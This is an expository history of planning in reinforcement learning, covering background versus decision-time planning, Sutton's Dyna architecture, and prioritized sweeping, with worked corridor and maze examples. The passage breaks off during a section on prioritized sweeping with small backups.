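# The origins of the distinction between background planning and decision-time planning in reinforcement learning

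## Two ways to use a model of the world

Background planning and decision-time planning are two ways of using a model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act by collecting reward. The program, or agent, has a model if it can predict what its actions will lead to. In background planning, the agent uses those predictions to gradually improve a stored rule or set of estimates that covers many situations, so that later it only has to look up an action. In decision-time planning, the agent waits until it meets a situation, then starts a new computation to choose one action for it.

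In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) named the two uses background planning and decision-time planning. Both practices are older. Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990, planned in the background, and chess programs had already been searching ahead from the position on the board for decades.

### States, rewards, policies and models

At each step, the agent is in some state, which here means whatever information it has about its situation, and takes an action. The environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will, responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, which often means passing up a small reward now.

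Most of the work in this history also discounts later rewards. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and the quantity the agent tries to maximize is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes on the step after, and 0.81 on the one after that. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward.

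A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. A value function estimates the total discounted reward expected from a state, or from an action taken in a state. A state can have a high value even if it gives no reward itself, as a square next to the exit of a maze may. The estimate for taking action a in state s is usually written Q(s,a). An agent that has these estimates also has a policy, since it can always take the action with the highest Q.

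Sutton and Barto define a model as anything the agent can use to predict the next state and reward. A programmer can supply the model in advance, as with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn it from experience, as a robot usually must. Some models list every possible outcome with its probability, while others produce one randomly drawn outcome at a time. The second kind is often much easier to build. In Sutton and Barto's example, a few lines of code can simulate throwing a dozen dice and adding them up, but working out the probability of every total takes more care. Either kind can generate simulated experience, which consists of transitions produced by the model instead of the real environment.

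As a rough memory aid, the McGill University lecture slides *Model-Based RL* pair the policy with reflexes and habits, the value function with intuition, and the model with thinking.

Planning here means any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. This is broader than the everyday meaning, since the output doesn't have to be a list of steps and can be just a slightly better table of numbers.

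### The Q-learning update

Many of the methods in this history rest on small corrections to stored values. The best-known correction is the one-step Q-learning update, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is a state, a the action taken in it, r the reward that followed and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest stored value among the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, made up of the reward plus that highest value discounted by γ. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference to add to the stored value. At α = 0.1 the stored value moves a tenth of the way to the new estimate, and at α = 1 the new estimate replaces it. If s′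 ends the episode, its value counts as zero.

The formula corrects one estimate using another, so each update carries information about a reward back only one step. It also works on any transition, real or simulated. Sutton and Barto describe a minimal planner that repeatedly picks a state and an action at random, gets the reward and next state from the model, and applies the update.

### A corridor

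As an example, consider an agent in a corridor of four squares, A–B–C–G. In A, B and C it can move left or right, and moving left in A leaves it where it is. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the step size α is 1. The agent has already explored, but it has used its experience only to learn an exact model, so every stored value is still 0. It will soon be back at A.

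A background planner uses the time before then. It runs three simulated moves through its model and updates after each:

| Simulated move | Calculation | New stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Right from C | 0 + 1 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] | 1 |
| Right from B | 0 + 1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] | 0.9 |
| Right from A | 0 + 1 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0] | 0.81 |

When the agent arrives at A, it reads two numbers, 0.81 for right and 0 for left, and moves right without consulting the model. It chooses its moves at B and C the same way.

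The planner needed so few updates partly because of their order. If it had gone from A to B to C, the first two updates would have changed nothing, because the value they needed did not exist yet, and the planner would have needed three passes to fill in the same three numbers. The extra passes matter little with four squares, but with a million states, choosing what to update next becomes a problem of its own.

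A decision-time planner stores nothing beforehand, so it arrives at A with a model and an empty table. It then looks three steps ahead. With two choices at each step, there are eight possible sequences of moves. Only right, right, right reaches G, and it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, while the other seven are worth 0. The agent moves right and discards these values. It plans again at B, where moving right is worth 0.9, and at C, where moving right is worth 1.

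Both planners arrive at the same numbers because a search that works back from G through the tree of possible moves performs the same arithmetic as the table above. Sutton and Barto point out that a program can carry out such a search as a series of one-step updates. The planners differ in when they compute, which states they plan for, and whether they keep any results after the move.

### Blocking the corridor

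Suppose a wall now stands between C and G, and the agent has discovered it and corrected its model. The model now predicts that moving right from C leads back to C with a reward of 0. The agent is at A again.

The decision-time planner runs its search as usual. All eight sequences come out at 0, so there is no longer a reason to go right. The planner adapts in a single decision because it has no old conclusion to undo.

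The background planner's model is now correct, but its table is wrong because correcting the model did not change the stored values, which are still 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If the agent must move before it has time for more updates, it reads 0.81 and heads toward the wall.

More updates will repair the table, but slowly. The repair has to start at C, because A and B each take their value from a neighbour, and updating them changes nothing until that neighbour's value has changed. The blocked move at C leads back to C, where the best stored value is still the obsolete 1, so the first update gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The next update gives 0.81, and the one after that 0.729. Because each new value is computed from the previous one, it takes 44 updates of that one entry to bring it below 0.01. B and A follow only as updates reach them in turn.

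These updates are all simulated, so the agent doesn't have to take a step, and a computer can do 44 of them in far less time than a robot needs to cross a room. A background planner can therefore recover quickly from a change if it has spare computation and chooses sensibly what to update. Until it makes those updates, however, it acts on values that are inconsistent with its model.

The decision-time planner's advantage depends on its model being accurate. If nobody had corrected the model, the planner's search would still have returned 0.81, and the planner would have walked to the wall like the other agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists quick adaptation as a key advantage of decision-time planning, also on the condition that the model is accurate.

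### Time, memory and adaptation

Decision-time planning adapts quickly, but it requires computation at every move. With two actions to choose from at each step, looking three steps ahead means considering eight sequences, ten steps means 1,024, and twenty means more than a million. Practical methods avoid trying them all, but they still take time before the agent can act. Sutton and Barto therefore recommend decision-time planning where fast responses are not needed, as in chess, where a program may have seconds or minutes for each move. Where the agent must react at once, they think it is generally better to plan in the background and then look up the answer.

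Memory limits, however, favor decision-time planning. The corridor needs a table of only six numbers, but chess has far too many positions for a table with an entry for each. A program that searches from the current position can store separate estimates for the millions of positions it reaches during the search, then discard them. This wastes little if the agent is unlikely to see the same state again soon, but it wastes more in a corridor that the agent walks every day. Later systems replace the table with a neural network, which uses a fixed amount of memory and generalizes to new states, though its estimates for any particular state may be rough.

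These considerations partly explain why the two kinds of planning developed separately. According to *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022), researchers developed decision-time methods mainly for problems such as board games, where the agent has an exact model and time to compute, and background methods for small grid worlds and video games, where the agent has to learn the model and respond quickly.

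An agent can also combine the two. If the agent at A has a stored value of 0.9 for being at B, it needs to look only one step ahead, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Sutton and Barto count even this single step as decision-time planning, though they call it an almost degenerate case. The stored value saves two steps of search, but if the wall goes up and the 0.9 is out of date, the one-step result will be wrong too, whereas the agent would have found the wall by searching three steps. An agent can also keep the results of a search, so that it starts further along the next time it comes to the same state.

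### Why this is not model-free versus model-based learning

The distinction between background and decision-time planning is easy to confuse with the better-known one between model-free and model-based methods. A model-free method learns a policy or value function directly from real experience and never predicts what an action will lead to, whereas a model-based method uses a model. Background and decision-time planning are both model-based. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that shares the textbook's title, covers both in its chapter on model-based methods. Alver and Precup likewise separate model-free from model-based learning before dividing model-based learning in two.

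The confusion is understandable because, at the moment of action, a background planner and a model-free agent both read a stored value. They differ in how they obtained it. In Murphy's small grid world, which is much like the corridor and has the same γ and α, a model-free agent applies the Q-learning update to its real moves. It reaches the same three values one episode at a time, with 1 after the first, 0.9 after the second and 0.81 after the third. The background planner computed all three from simulated moves before it returned to A.

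An example in Sutton and Barto shows the difference better than the corridor, because it includes alternative routes. A rat in a maze turns left or right at a first junction, then left or right again at a second. The two boxes on the left side hold rewards of 0 and 4, and those on the right side hold 2 and 3. A well-trained rat goes left, then right, for the 4. Someone then puts the rat directly into that box, where it finds that the reward has dropped to 1. If the rat relies on model-free values, its estimate for turning left at the first junction does not change, since it did not make that turn. It has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before that estimate reflects the lower reward. If it plans with a model, it can combine the new reward with what it already knows of the layout and go right twice for the 3.

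Sutton and Barto use the maze to contrast model-free with model-based behaviour. They leave open when the planning takes place, and either kind of planning would fit the example. A decision-time planner would compare the four routes at the first junction. A background planner would need two simulated updates (with α = 1 and no discounting): one to lower the value of the second turn from 4 to 1, and one to do the same for the first turn, after which the 3 on the other side is the higher value. If the rat reached the junction before those two updates, it would turn left, as the model-free rat does. An observer who saw only that run could not tell this rat from the model-free one.

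A later paper, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), notes that decision-time planning in reinforcement learning usually means interaction with an explicit world model. Its own working definition drops the word "explicit" so that the term can cover an agent whose designers never gave it such a model. The definition does not include background planning.

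## Dyna and planning between actions

Dyna is a design for agents that learn a model of their world while acting in it and use that model for background planning. Richard Sutton developed it at GTE Laboratories and described it in short papers in 1990 and 1991. Background planning and decision-time planning had no agreed names yet, but Sutton already treated them as different ways to run an agent.

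### Reactive and deliberative agents

Sutton was writing during a debate about how much an agent should think before it acts. A deliberative agent searches a model for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal, then carries them out. A reactive agent acts at once, using a stored response for each situation, but those responses must be determined beforehand.

Whitehead and Ballard, who studied learning agents in the same period, described two ways to produce reactive rules. Some researchers wrote a model of the world by hand and had a program compile it into rules. Marcel Schoppers, who took this approach, called the result a universal plan because it held a reaction for every situation the agent might meet. Other researchers let the agent learn its responses by trial and error. Designers using this method did not have to supply complete knowledge in advance, and the agent could adapt when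 circumstances changed, but researchers had by then tried it only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole.

In *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) related one version of Dyna to universal plans. A Dyna agent chooses actions as a reactive agent does, by looking them up in a stored policy. It also keeps revising that policy, partly from real experience and partly by planning with a model it has learned.

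In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a summary for the 1990 NIPS conference, Sutton described the policy as a kind of plan, but one that depends entirely on the current input. A list of moves such as "up, up, right" may be useless after one slip, whereas a policy still gives an action for the square where the agent lands.

### Earlier agents with learned models

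The idea of trying out actions in an internal model is much older than Dyna. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that thinking works this way, and Sutton and his colleagues repeatedly cited him. In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, a report for the US Air Force, Barto and Sutton (1981) built small simulated networks that looked for rewarding actions. One network searched in its environment and another in an internal model of that environment. The network with the model showed a simple form of latent learning, as a rat does when it explores a maze without reward and later uses what it learned once food is there.

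Sutton and Pinette (1985), in *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*, tested the benefit more directly. They simulated a maze with four places where the choice between left and right mattered. The wrong choice still led to the goal, but more slowly, so a learner without a model could easily settle for a slow route. Two systems first made 100 circuits of the maze with no reward, and only one of them used these circuits to build a model. Both then made 100 circuits with a reward at the goal. In all ten runs, the system with the model reached optimal or nearly optimal performance after three rewarded circuits, while the other remained erratic and far from optimal. The result is more convincing because Sutton and Pinette had tuned the settings of only the system without a model. However, the comparison counts only rewarded circuits and leaves out the exploration needed to build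 the model.

Sutton and Pinette also listed two questions that an agent might use a model to answer. The first, asked before acting, is "how desirable are the consequences of this possible action?" The second, asked after acting, is how well the action seems to have turned out. Answering the first question is a simple kind of decision-time planning. Their maze system used only the second. After each move, it checked whether the model's prediction of future reward had risen or fallen, and adjusted a stored preference for left or right accordingly. The system therefore used the model to improve a stored policy, as Dyna does, but it never trained on simulated moves.

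### The Dyna loop

A Dyna agent stores a policy, a value function or both, together with a model that may start out empty. It then repeats a short loop:

1. It takes the action a that its policy gives for the current state s.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It uses this real transition to correct its stored values and policy.
4. It updates the model, so that the model predicts r and s′ for action a in state s.
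5. It picks a state and an action, gets a predicted reward and next state from the model, and makes the same kind of correction as in step 3. It does this k times.
6. It returns to step 1.

Step 5 is the planning step. It uses the same learning rule as step 3 and corrects the same stored numbers, so it needs almost no extra machinery. The only difference is that the transition comes from the model instead of the world. With k = 0, the agent is an ordinary model-free learner that also maintains a model.

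Sutton built two main versions. Dyna-AHC takes its name from the adaptive heuristic critic, a learning method that he had developed with Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson. It stores the policy separately from the value of each state, V(s), which Sutton calls the evaluation function. After each real or simulated transition, it computes the error

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the error is positive, the action turned out better than expected, so the system raises V(s) and makes the action more likely in that state. If the error is negative, it does the opposite. For example, when the agent first enters a goal worth 1, the error is 1 + γ × 0 − 0 = 1, so the system raises the value of the square next to the goal and the tendency to make that last move.

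Dyna-Q uses the Q-learning update instead. It has a single table of Q(s,a) values and no separate policy. Sutton considered it arguably simpler to implement and use. The difference between the two versions mattered a great deal when the world changed.

### Why many shallow searches can replace a deep one

Sutton called step 5 "relaxation planning". In numerical mathematics, relaxation means adjusting each of many linked quantities to fit its neighbours, over and over, until they all agree. In Dyna, the linked quantities are the values of states. They agree when every state satisfies

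V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)]

where the maximum is over the actions available in s and E is the average over their possible outcomes. (Sutton first writes the equation without γ.) In words, a state should be worth as much as its best action, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Sutton puts the equals sign in quotation marks, because the equation is a goal for the planner and need not be true yet.

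With a complete model, the planner can calculate the right-hand side by looking one action ahead, then move V(s) toward the result. Each step is a search one move deep, but Sutton says a series of them eventually gives the same result as a conventional search of any depth.

To see why, suppose that all values start at 0 and the planner updates every state once, using only these starting values. Each V(s) now equals the most reward the agent can expect from one action. In the next round, the planner looks one action ahead and adds these one-action values, so each V(s) covers the best two actions. After n rounds it covers the best n actions, just as a search n actions deep would. Discounting makes the rewards after those n actions matter less as n grows. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1, everything after the first 100 actions can add at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about 0.0003.

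Reusing values reduces the computation. Sutton's test maze had 47 open squares, four actions per square and a shortest route of 14 moves. An exhaustive search would have to try 4¹⁴ sequences of 14 moves, or about 268 million. Fourteen rounds of one-step searches over all the squares take about 2,600 calculations and give values for every square instead of only the starting one. The difference is smaller in practice because a good search program detects squares it has already reached by another route.

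Working with single actions also helps when outcomes are uncertain. A planner that evaluates sequences of actions has to allow for every way each sequence could go, whereas one that stores values only needs the possible results of the next action. Sutton thought this was important for learned models, which are likely to be uncertain.

The general method of solving a decision problem through such equations is dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in 1957. Its classical form assumes a complete model and sweeps through all the states. In *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1991) described Dyna's planning as an incremental form that continually makes small updates to the stored values and policy and can work with an incomplete or inaccurate model. Watkins had already used the term "incremental dynamic programming" in 1989.

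Unlike this scheme, Dyna-AHC samples an action from its current policy and a single outcome from its model, instead of taking the maximum over all actions. Its values therefore estimate how well the agent would do under the current policy, and they improve as the policy improves.

### What Sutton meant by "execution-time planning"

In the abstracts of both 1990 papers, Sutton calls Dyna a combination of trial-and-error learning and "execution-time planning". The term meant planning while the agent is running, though to a modern reader it sounds like decision-time planning. Sutton was contrasting this with planning in advance, as when a program compiles a universal plan before the agent takes its first step. Dyna could not plan everything in advance because it had to learn its model along the way.

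In 1991, Sutton began to describe when planning happens relative to each action, instead of relative to the agent's whole lifetime, although the design had not changed. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes execution as fully reactive, in the sense that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". In the other 1991 paper, Sutton wrote that the reactive system produces actions with minimal delay, while planning gradually makes them optimal, however much search that takes.

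In the loop above, the agent observes its new state at step 2 and runs k simulated updates at step 5 before it acts there, so planning does come between perception and action. That order is partly a convenience of running everything on one processor. The updates could run in parallel, and the agent could interrupt them after any one and still have an action ready. More importantly, the simulated moves, unlike those in a decision-time search, do not have to start from the agent's current state and may concern a square on the other side of the maze.

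Sutton's contemporaries could therefore have placed Dyna next to the two designs they already knew:

| Design | When it plans | How it chooses an action | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | When it needs to act | Searches a model from the current state | The plan, until the agent has carried it out |
| Reactive system | Before the agent runs, or never | Looks up a stored response | A fixed set of responses |
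| Dyna | While the agent runs | Looks up a stored response | Values and responses that keep changing |

A conventional planner computes the values of a search tree on demand and then discards them, whereas Dyna stores its evaluations and corrects them a little at a time. Sutton and Barto later named this distinction, but in 1991 Sutton used it to distinguish Dyna from competing designs. He had not yet presented the two approaches as general uses of a model that one agent might combine.

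When a task has too many states for a table, an agent that keeps evaluations in memory needs a learning method that generalizes from some states to others. Sutton called the abilities of such methods a significant limitation of the approach. His guarantee that the actions will eventually be optimal relies on theory for tables, and it does not cover how good the actions are before then, when the agent is already using them.

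### A maze with 0, 10 and 100 planning steps

Sutton tested Dyna-AHC in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid with some squares blocked. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and stayed where it was if it ran into an obstacle. Entering the goal gave a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start, and every other move gave 0. The agent knew nothing about the maze beforehand.

Sutton compared agents that made 0, 10 or 100 simulated moves for every real one, and averaged the results over 100 runs. All of them shortened their route with practice, but the agents that planned did so much faster. With 100 simulated moves per real move, the agent had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

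The agents' policies halfway through the second trip show why planning sped up learning. On the first trip, every agent wanders until it happens on the goal, and only its last move earns a reward. An agent without planning learns just that move, then about one more on each later trip. An agent that plans also starts its second trip knowing only the last move, but while it wanders near the start, its simulated moves extend the route backward from the goal. By the end of that trip, its policy reaches almost all the way back to the start.

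Sutton and Barto reran the experiment with Dyna-Q for their textbook and averaged the results over 30 runs. The first trip took about 1,700 moves whether or not the agent planned, since there was no reward to plan with until it ended. After that, an agent without planning needed about 25 trips to reach its best performance. An agent that made 5 simulated moves per real move needed about five trips, and one that made 50 needed three. Sutton and Barto had chosen the step size and the rate of random exploration to suit the agent without planning, so poor settings do not explain its slowness.

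Both experiments measure performance by real moves, not computation. The agent with 50 simulated moves makes 51 updates for each real step, so its advantage is largest where real experience is hard to get and computation is plentiful. Sutton and Barto note that the learner without planning looks especially poor because it carries rewards back one step at a time. A model-free method that updates several steps at once would do better, but it would still learn only from the squares on its actual path, whereas a planner can go back over everything it has seen.

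### Blocked paths and shortcuts

In the first maze, the agent's model was incomplete but never wrong. To see what happens when a model becomes outdated, Sutton changed two mazes while the agents were using them. He compared Dyna-AHC with two forms of Dyna-Q, Dyna-Q− and Dyna-Q+. All three made ten simulated moves for each real one, and only Dyna-Q+ received a bonus for exploring.

The blocking experiment began with a short path to the goal. After 1,000 moves, Sutton closed it and opened a longer one elsewhere. He ran the agents for another 2,000 moves and averaged the results over 50 runs. Both forms of Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 moves, but Dyna-AHC earned almost no further reward.

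Dyna-AHC probably failed because it stores its policy separately from its values. When the agent hits the new wall, it stays where it is and gets no reward, so the error is 0 + γV(s) − V(s). This negative error weakens the policy's preference for moving toward the wall, but it also lowers V(s), which makes the next error smaller. Once V(s) reaches 0, the error is also 0 and the policy stops changing, even if it still strongly favours the blocked move. Simulated moves help little because Dyna-AHC chooses them with the same policy. Dyna-Q has no separate policy, so its choice changes when the value of the blocked move falls below that of another move.

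In the shortcut experiment, only a long path was open at first, and all three agents learned it. After 3,000 moves, Sutton opened a shorter path without closing the long one. Dyna-Q+ found the shorter path, while Dyna-AHC and Dyna-Q− kept using the long one for the rest of the experiment.

When a path is blocked, the agent walks into the obstacle and corrects its model. It can miss a new opening, though, because its old route still works and it has no reason to look elsewhere. Sutton and Barto explain in their account of the shortcut maze that further planning makes this problem worse, because the model contains no shortcut and every extra update strengthens the agent's preference for the long path. Occasional random moves rarely help, since the agent would have to make many of them in the right order to discover the opening.

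Dyna-Q+ gets around this by keeping track of n, the number of time steps since the agent last tried each action in each state. It adds a bonus to the reward in the Q-learning update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + κ√n + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here κ (kappa) is a small constant that sets the strength of the bonus. The longer an action has gone untried, the more attractive it becomes.

For example, suppose the best ordinary move from a square is worth 0.5 and γ is 0.95. The model still predicts that moving into a wall that has since been removed leaves the agent where it is. Without a bonus, that move is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so the agent never chooses it. If κ is 0.001, the bonus reaches the missing 0.025 after 625 time steps, when √n is 25. From then on, ignoring any bonuses on the other moves, the agent prefers to try that move.

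Because the bonus is part of the stored value, planning spreads it backward like any other reward, so the agent can travel a long way to check a square it has not visited for a long time. Sutton also let Dyna-Q+ simulate actions it had never tried, initially assuming that they give no reward and change nothing. This allowed the bonus to draw the agent toward untested moves too.

Dyna-Q+ learned the long path faster than the other agents but kept making exploratory detours afterwards. Sutton observed that, as a result, it earned reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened. In a world that never changes, it would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q−. He suggested that another learning process might adjust the strength of the exploration bonus to how often the world changes.

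### Old values and old models

In the previous section's corridor example, the agent's model was up to date but its stored values were not. Dyna-AHC's failure in the blocking maze is a more persistent case of the same problem, because the system kept its old behavior even after experience had contradicted it. A decision-time planner would have stopped walking into the wall as soon as its model included the wall.

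It might not have reached the goal sooner than Dyna-Q, though. Once the old path was closed, the agent's model contained no working route, so the agent had to find the new opening by exploring. Dyna-Q ran about 8,000 simulated updates during those 800 moves, but Sutton's results do not show how much of the delay came from correcting old values and how much from looking for the opening.

In the shortcut maze, by contrast, the stored values agreed with the model, but the model was out of date, so decision-time planning would not have helped. Both kinds of planner need an incentive to test the model, and Dyna-Q+ provides one through its exploration bonus.

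Sutton acknowledged that the mazes in these experiments were small enough to represent with tables, that the agent always knew exactly where it was, and that each task ended at a goal, but he regarded these as limits of the tests and not of Dyna. He also called the agents' search control trivial, because the rule for choosing which states and actions to simulate amounted to random exploration. As in the corridor, a poor order wastes updates. Within three years, two groups independently developed prioritized sweeping, which performs the most useful updates first.

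## Prioritized sweeping and the choice of what to plan about

Because Dyna chose its simulated moves more or less at random, most of its early updates changed nothing. A simulated move between two squares that are both still worth 0 does not change the table. In a survey of reinforcement learning, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) called Dyna "relatively undirected" and particularly unhelpful when the agent has just reached the goal or is stuck in a dead end.

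Two groups solved this problem. Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson at MIT gave a short account in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning* at the 1992 NIPS conference and a longer one in *Prioritized Sweeping* in 1993. Jing Peng and Ronald Williams at Northeastern University presented a very similar method, which became known as Queue-Dyna, in *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework* (1993). Both methods keep a queue of possible updates and start with those likely to change the stored values most.

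### The queue and the record of predecessors

When a state's value changes, the only one-step updates worth making are for actions that lead directly into that state. To work backward to these actions, the agent records each state's predecessors, the states and actions it has seen lead there. A full table of which state can follow which would be enormous for thousands of states, but Moore and Atkeson allocated memory only for transitions that had occurred.

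The algorithm is simplest when each action always has the same result. After a real move, in which action a in state s gives reward r and leads to s′, the agent does the following:

1. It stores r and s′ in its model and adds the pair (s,a) to the predecessors of s′.
2. It calculates how far the stored value is from its new estimate: p = |r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)|. This is the pair's priority.
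3. If p is above a small threshold θ (theta), it puts the pair in the queue.
4. It takes the pair with the highest priority out of the queue and applies the Q-learning update, using the reward and next state from the model.
5. It calculates p for every predecessor of the state it has just updated and queues those above θ. If a pair is already in the queue, the higher priority counts.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has made n updates or the queue is empty, and then takes its next action.

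Any pairs still in the queue wait for the next round. The threshold stops the agent from pursuing changes too small to matter.

Moore and Atkeson's version also handles actions with uncertain results. Its queue holds states instead of state–action pairs, and each update considers every known outcome of every action:

V(s) ← max [R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′)V(s′)]

Here the maximum is over actions, R(s,a) is the average reward seen after taking action a in state s, and T(s,a,s′) is the fraction of those times that s′ followed. If the update changes V(s) by an amount Δ, a predecessor s̄ from which action a can lead to s gets the priority

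T(s̄,a,s) × Δ

unless its priority is already higher. Suppose V(s) changes by 0.5. A predecessor with an action that always leads to s gets a priority of 0.5, while one whose action leads there a fifth of the time gets 0.1 and has to wait.

Moore and Atkeson put the state the agent has just left at the top of the queue, whatever its priority. The listing in their conference paper has no threshold, so the loop ends only after a preset number of steps or when the queue is empty. They described the closest relative of their method as A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm that also uses a queue to decide which state to examine next.

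### Counting updates in a corridor

A corridor with L squares before the goal shows how much the order of updates matters. The agent can only move forward, so there are L state–action pairs. The step size α is 1 and all values start at 0. When the agent first reaches the goal, one direct update gives the last pair a value of 1.

From then on, only one update is useful at a time, the one for the pair just behind the last corrected one. A uniform random draw picks that pair with probability 1/L, so finding it takes L draws on average. The planner has to do this L − 1 times, which takes L(L − 1) updates on average. With a queue, it needs only one update for each remaining pair, or L − 1 in total. For L = 10, that means an average of 90 random updates, compared with 9 from the queue. For L = 1,000, it means 999,000 compared with 999.

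The difference is usually smaller in an open maze, where many squares border the region that already has correct values, so a random draw is more likely to land on one of them. The count for the queue also assumes that θ is low enough for the sweep to continue all the way back. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.01, the sweep through a corridor of 100 squares would stop after the 44 pairs nearest the goal, because the discounted reward is below 0.01 further back.

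Updating states in a good order doesn't help with every correction. In the blocked corridor from the first section, C becomes its own predecessor, and bringing C's value below 0.01 takes 44 updates even with the queue. With θ at 0.01, the planner would stop after 22 updates and leave the value at about 0.1, because the next change would be below the threshold.

### Less data and less computation

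Moore and Atkeson first tested prioritized sweeping on prediction, with no actions to choose. They generated random systems of 500 states, including 16 end points coloured black or white, and had each method estimate the probability of ending at a white one from every state. The classical method re-solved the whole model after each observation, while temporal differencing, a model-free method, made one small correction. After 100,000 observations, prioritized sweeping and the classical method both had an average error of 0.024. After 300 seconds of computing, the error was 0.021 for prioritized sweeping, 0.079 for temporal differencing and 0.23 for the classical method, which had processed far fewer observations.

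Moore and Atkeson then compared prioritized sweeping with Dyna in mazes, allowing each method to process ten states per real move. They tested both a carefully tuned ordinary Dyna and an "optimistic" version that used their own exploration method, which assumes that unfamiliar parts of the maze are rewarding. Including the optimistic version separates the benefit of the queue from that of better exploration. In the largest maze, with 4,528 states, prioritized sweeping needed 59,000 observations before 98% of its decisions were optimal, while optimistic Dyna needed 245,000. Ordinary Dyna had not reached that level after 500,000, so exploration accounts for part of the improvement over the original design.

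The advantage depended on the maze. In a maze of 117 states, prioritized sweeping needed 1,200 observations and optimistic Dyna only 900. When Moore and Atkeson made half of all moves in the largest maze go astray at random, prioritized sweeping needed 200,000 observations and optimistic Dyna 310,000, a much narrower gap. This is probably because an agent in a noisy maze has to try each action many times to learn the probabilities of its outcomes, and updating states in a better order doesn't make up for missing data.

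In another task, which had about 15,000 states, the agent had to move a rod around obstacles by sliding and turning it. With 100 updates allowed per real step, optimistic Dyna found the best path after 55,000 steps and 1,500 seconds, and prioritized sweeping found it after 14,000 steps and 330 seconds. Q-learning and ordinary Dyna did not get a quarter of the way to the goal in 200,000 steps.

Moore and Atkeson also raised the limit to 2,000 updates per step. Optimistic Dyna then needed only 21,000 steps, but took 2,900 seconds. Prioritized sweeping improved only slightly, to 13,500 steps, and took no extra time. They concluded that 100 well-chosen updates already extracted almost all the useful information from the observations, and conjectured that solving the whole model after each step, which would have taken days, would do little better.

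Kaelbling, Littman and Moore reported both real steps and updates (backups) for a grid of 3,277 states. All three methods explored optimistically, and the two planners could make up to 200 backups per step:

| Needed to converge | Q-learning | Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps | 531,000 | 62,000 | 28,000 |
| Backups | 531,000 | 3,055,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Backups per real step | 1 | about 49 | about 36 |

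Dyna needed about a ninth as many steps as Q-learning but almost six times as many backups. Prioritized sweeping needed less than half as many steps as Dyna. It also made a third as many backups, partly because its queue often emptied before it reached the backup limit, but that was still almost twice as many as Q-learning made. The backup counts leave out the work of maintaining the queue. The times in the rod task include that work, and prioritized sweeping was still more than four times as fast as optimistic Dyna.

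These comparisons come from the method's inventors, and Moore also co-wrote the survey. However, Peng and Williams independently reached a similar result. In data that Sutton and Barto's textbook adapts from Peng and Williams, prioritized sweeping clearly outperformed Dyna-Q in mazes of up to about 6,000 states, with at most five updates per real move.

### Why it is still background planning

Prioritized sweeping ties planning more closely to the agent's immediate situation than Dyna does. Each round of planning starts from the state the agent has just left and happens before its next action. Prioritized sweeping might therefore look like decision-time planning if judged by timing alone.

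The sweep works backward, though. When an agent in the corridor enters G, the sweep corrects C, then B, then A, which are all behind the agent, so the corrections help on its next trip. A decision-time planner would instead start from the agent's new state and examine what could follow. According to Moore and Atkeson, if a move brings no surprise, the algorithm immediately processes other states left in the queue, which may be far from the agent.

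The two also start for different reasons. Brea (2017), in *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, contrasts a forward search before every decision with a backward search whenever the agent makes an important discovery. An agent that knows its maze well may take many steps with an empty queue, while a decision-time planner would search at each one. Brea describes prioritized sweeping as background planning and notes that it needs no more computation at decision time than a model-free method with learned Q-values.

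Moore and Atkeson's version is slightly closer to decision-time planning because it stores values for states rather than actions. To choose an action, the agent must either look one step ahead in its model or also store the best action it found at each update. Either way, the results of the sweep stay in memory and cover many states besides the current one.

An agent that works backward from surprises may waste updates on states it will never visit again. Peng and Williams also explored focusing forward, on states the agent was likely to reach soon, which is closer to what search programs do.

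### Cheaper updates and larger problems

Of the two original methods, Moore and Atkeson's recalculates a state's value from all its possible successors in each update. Peng and Williams's method, in its version for uncertain outcomes, corrects an action's value for one successor at a time, so each update takes less computation but changes the value less.

Van Seijen and Sutton (2013), in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, found a way to make the cheap kind more effective. If the value of state s changes by Δ, the planner can adjust each action leading there without looking at its other outcomes:

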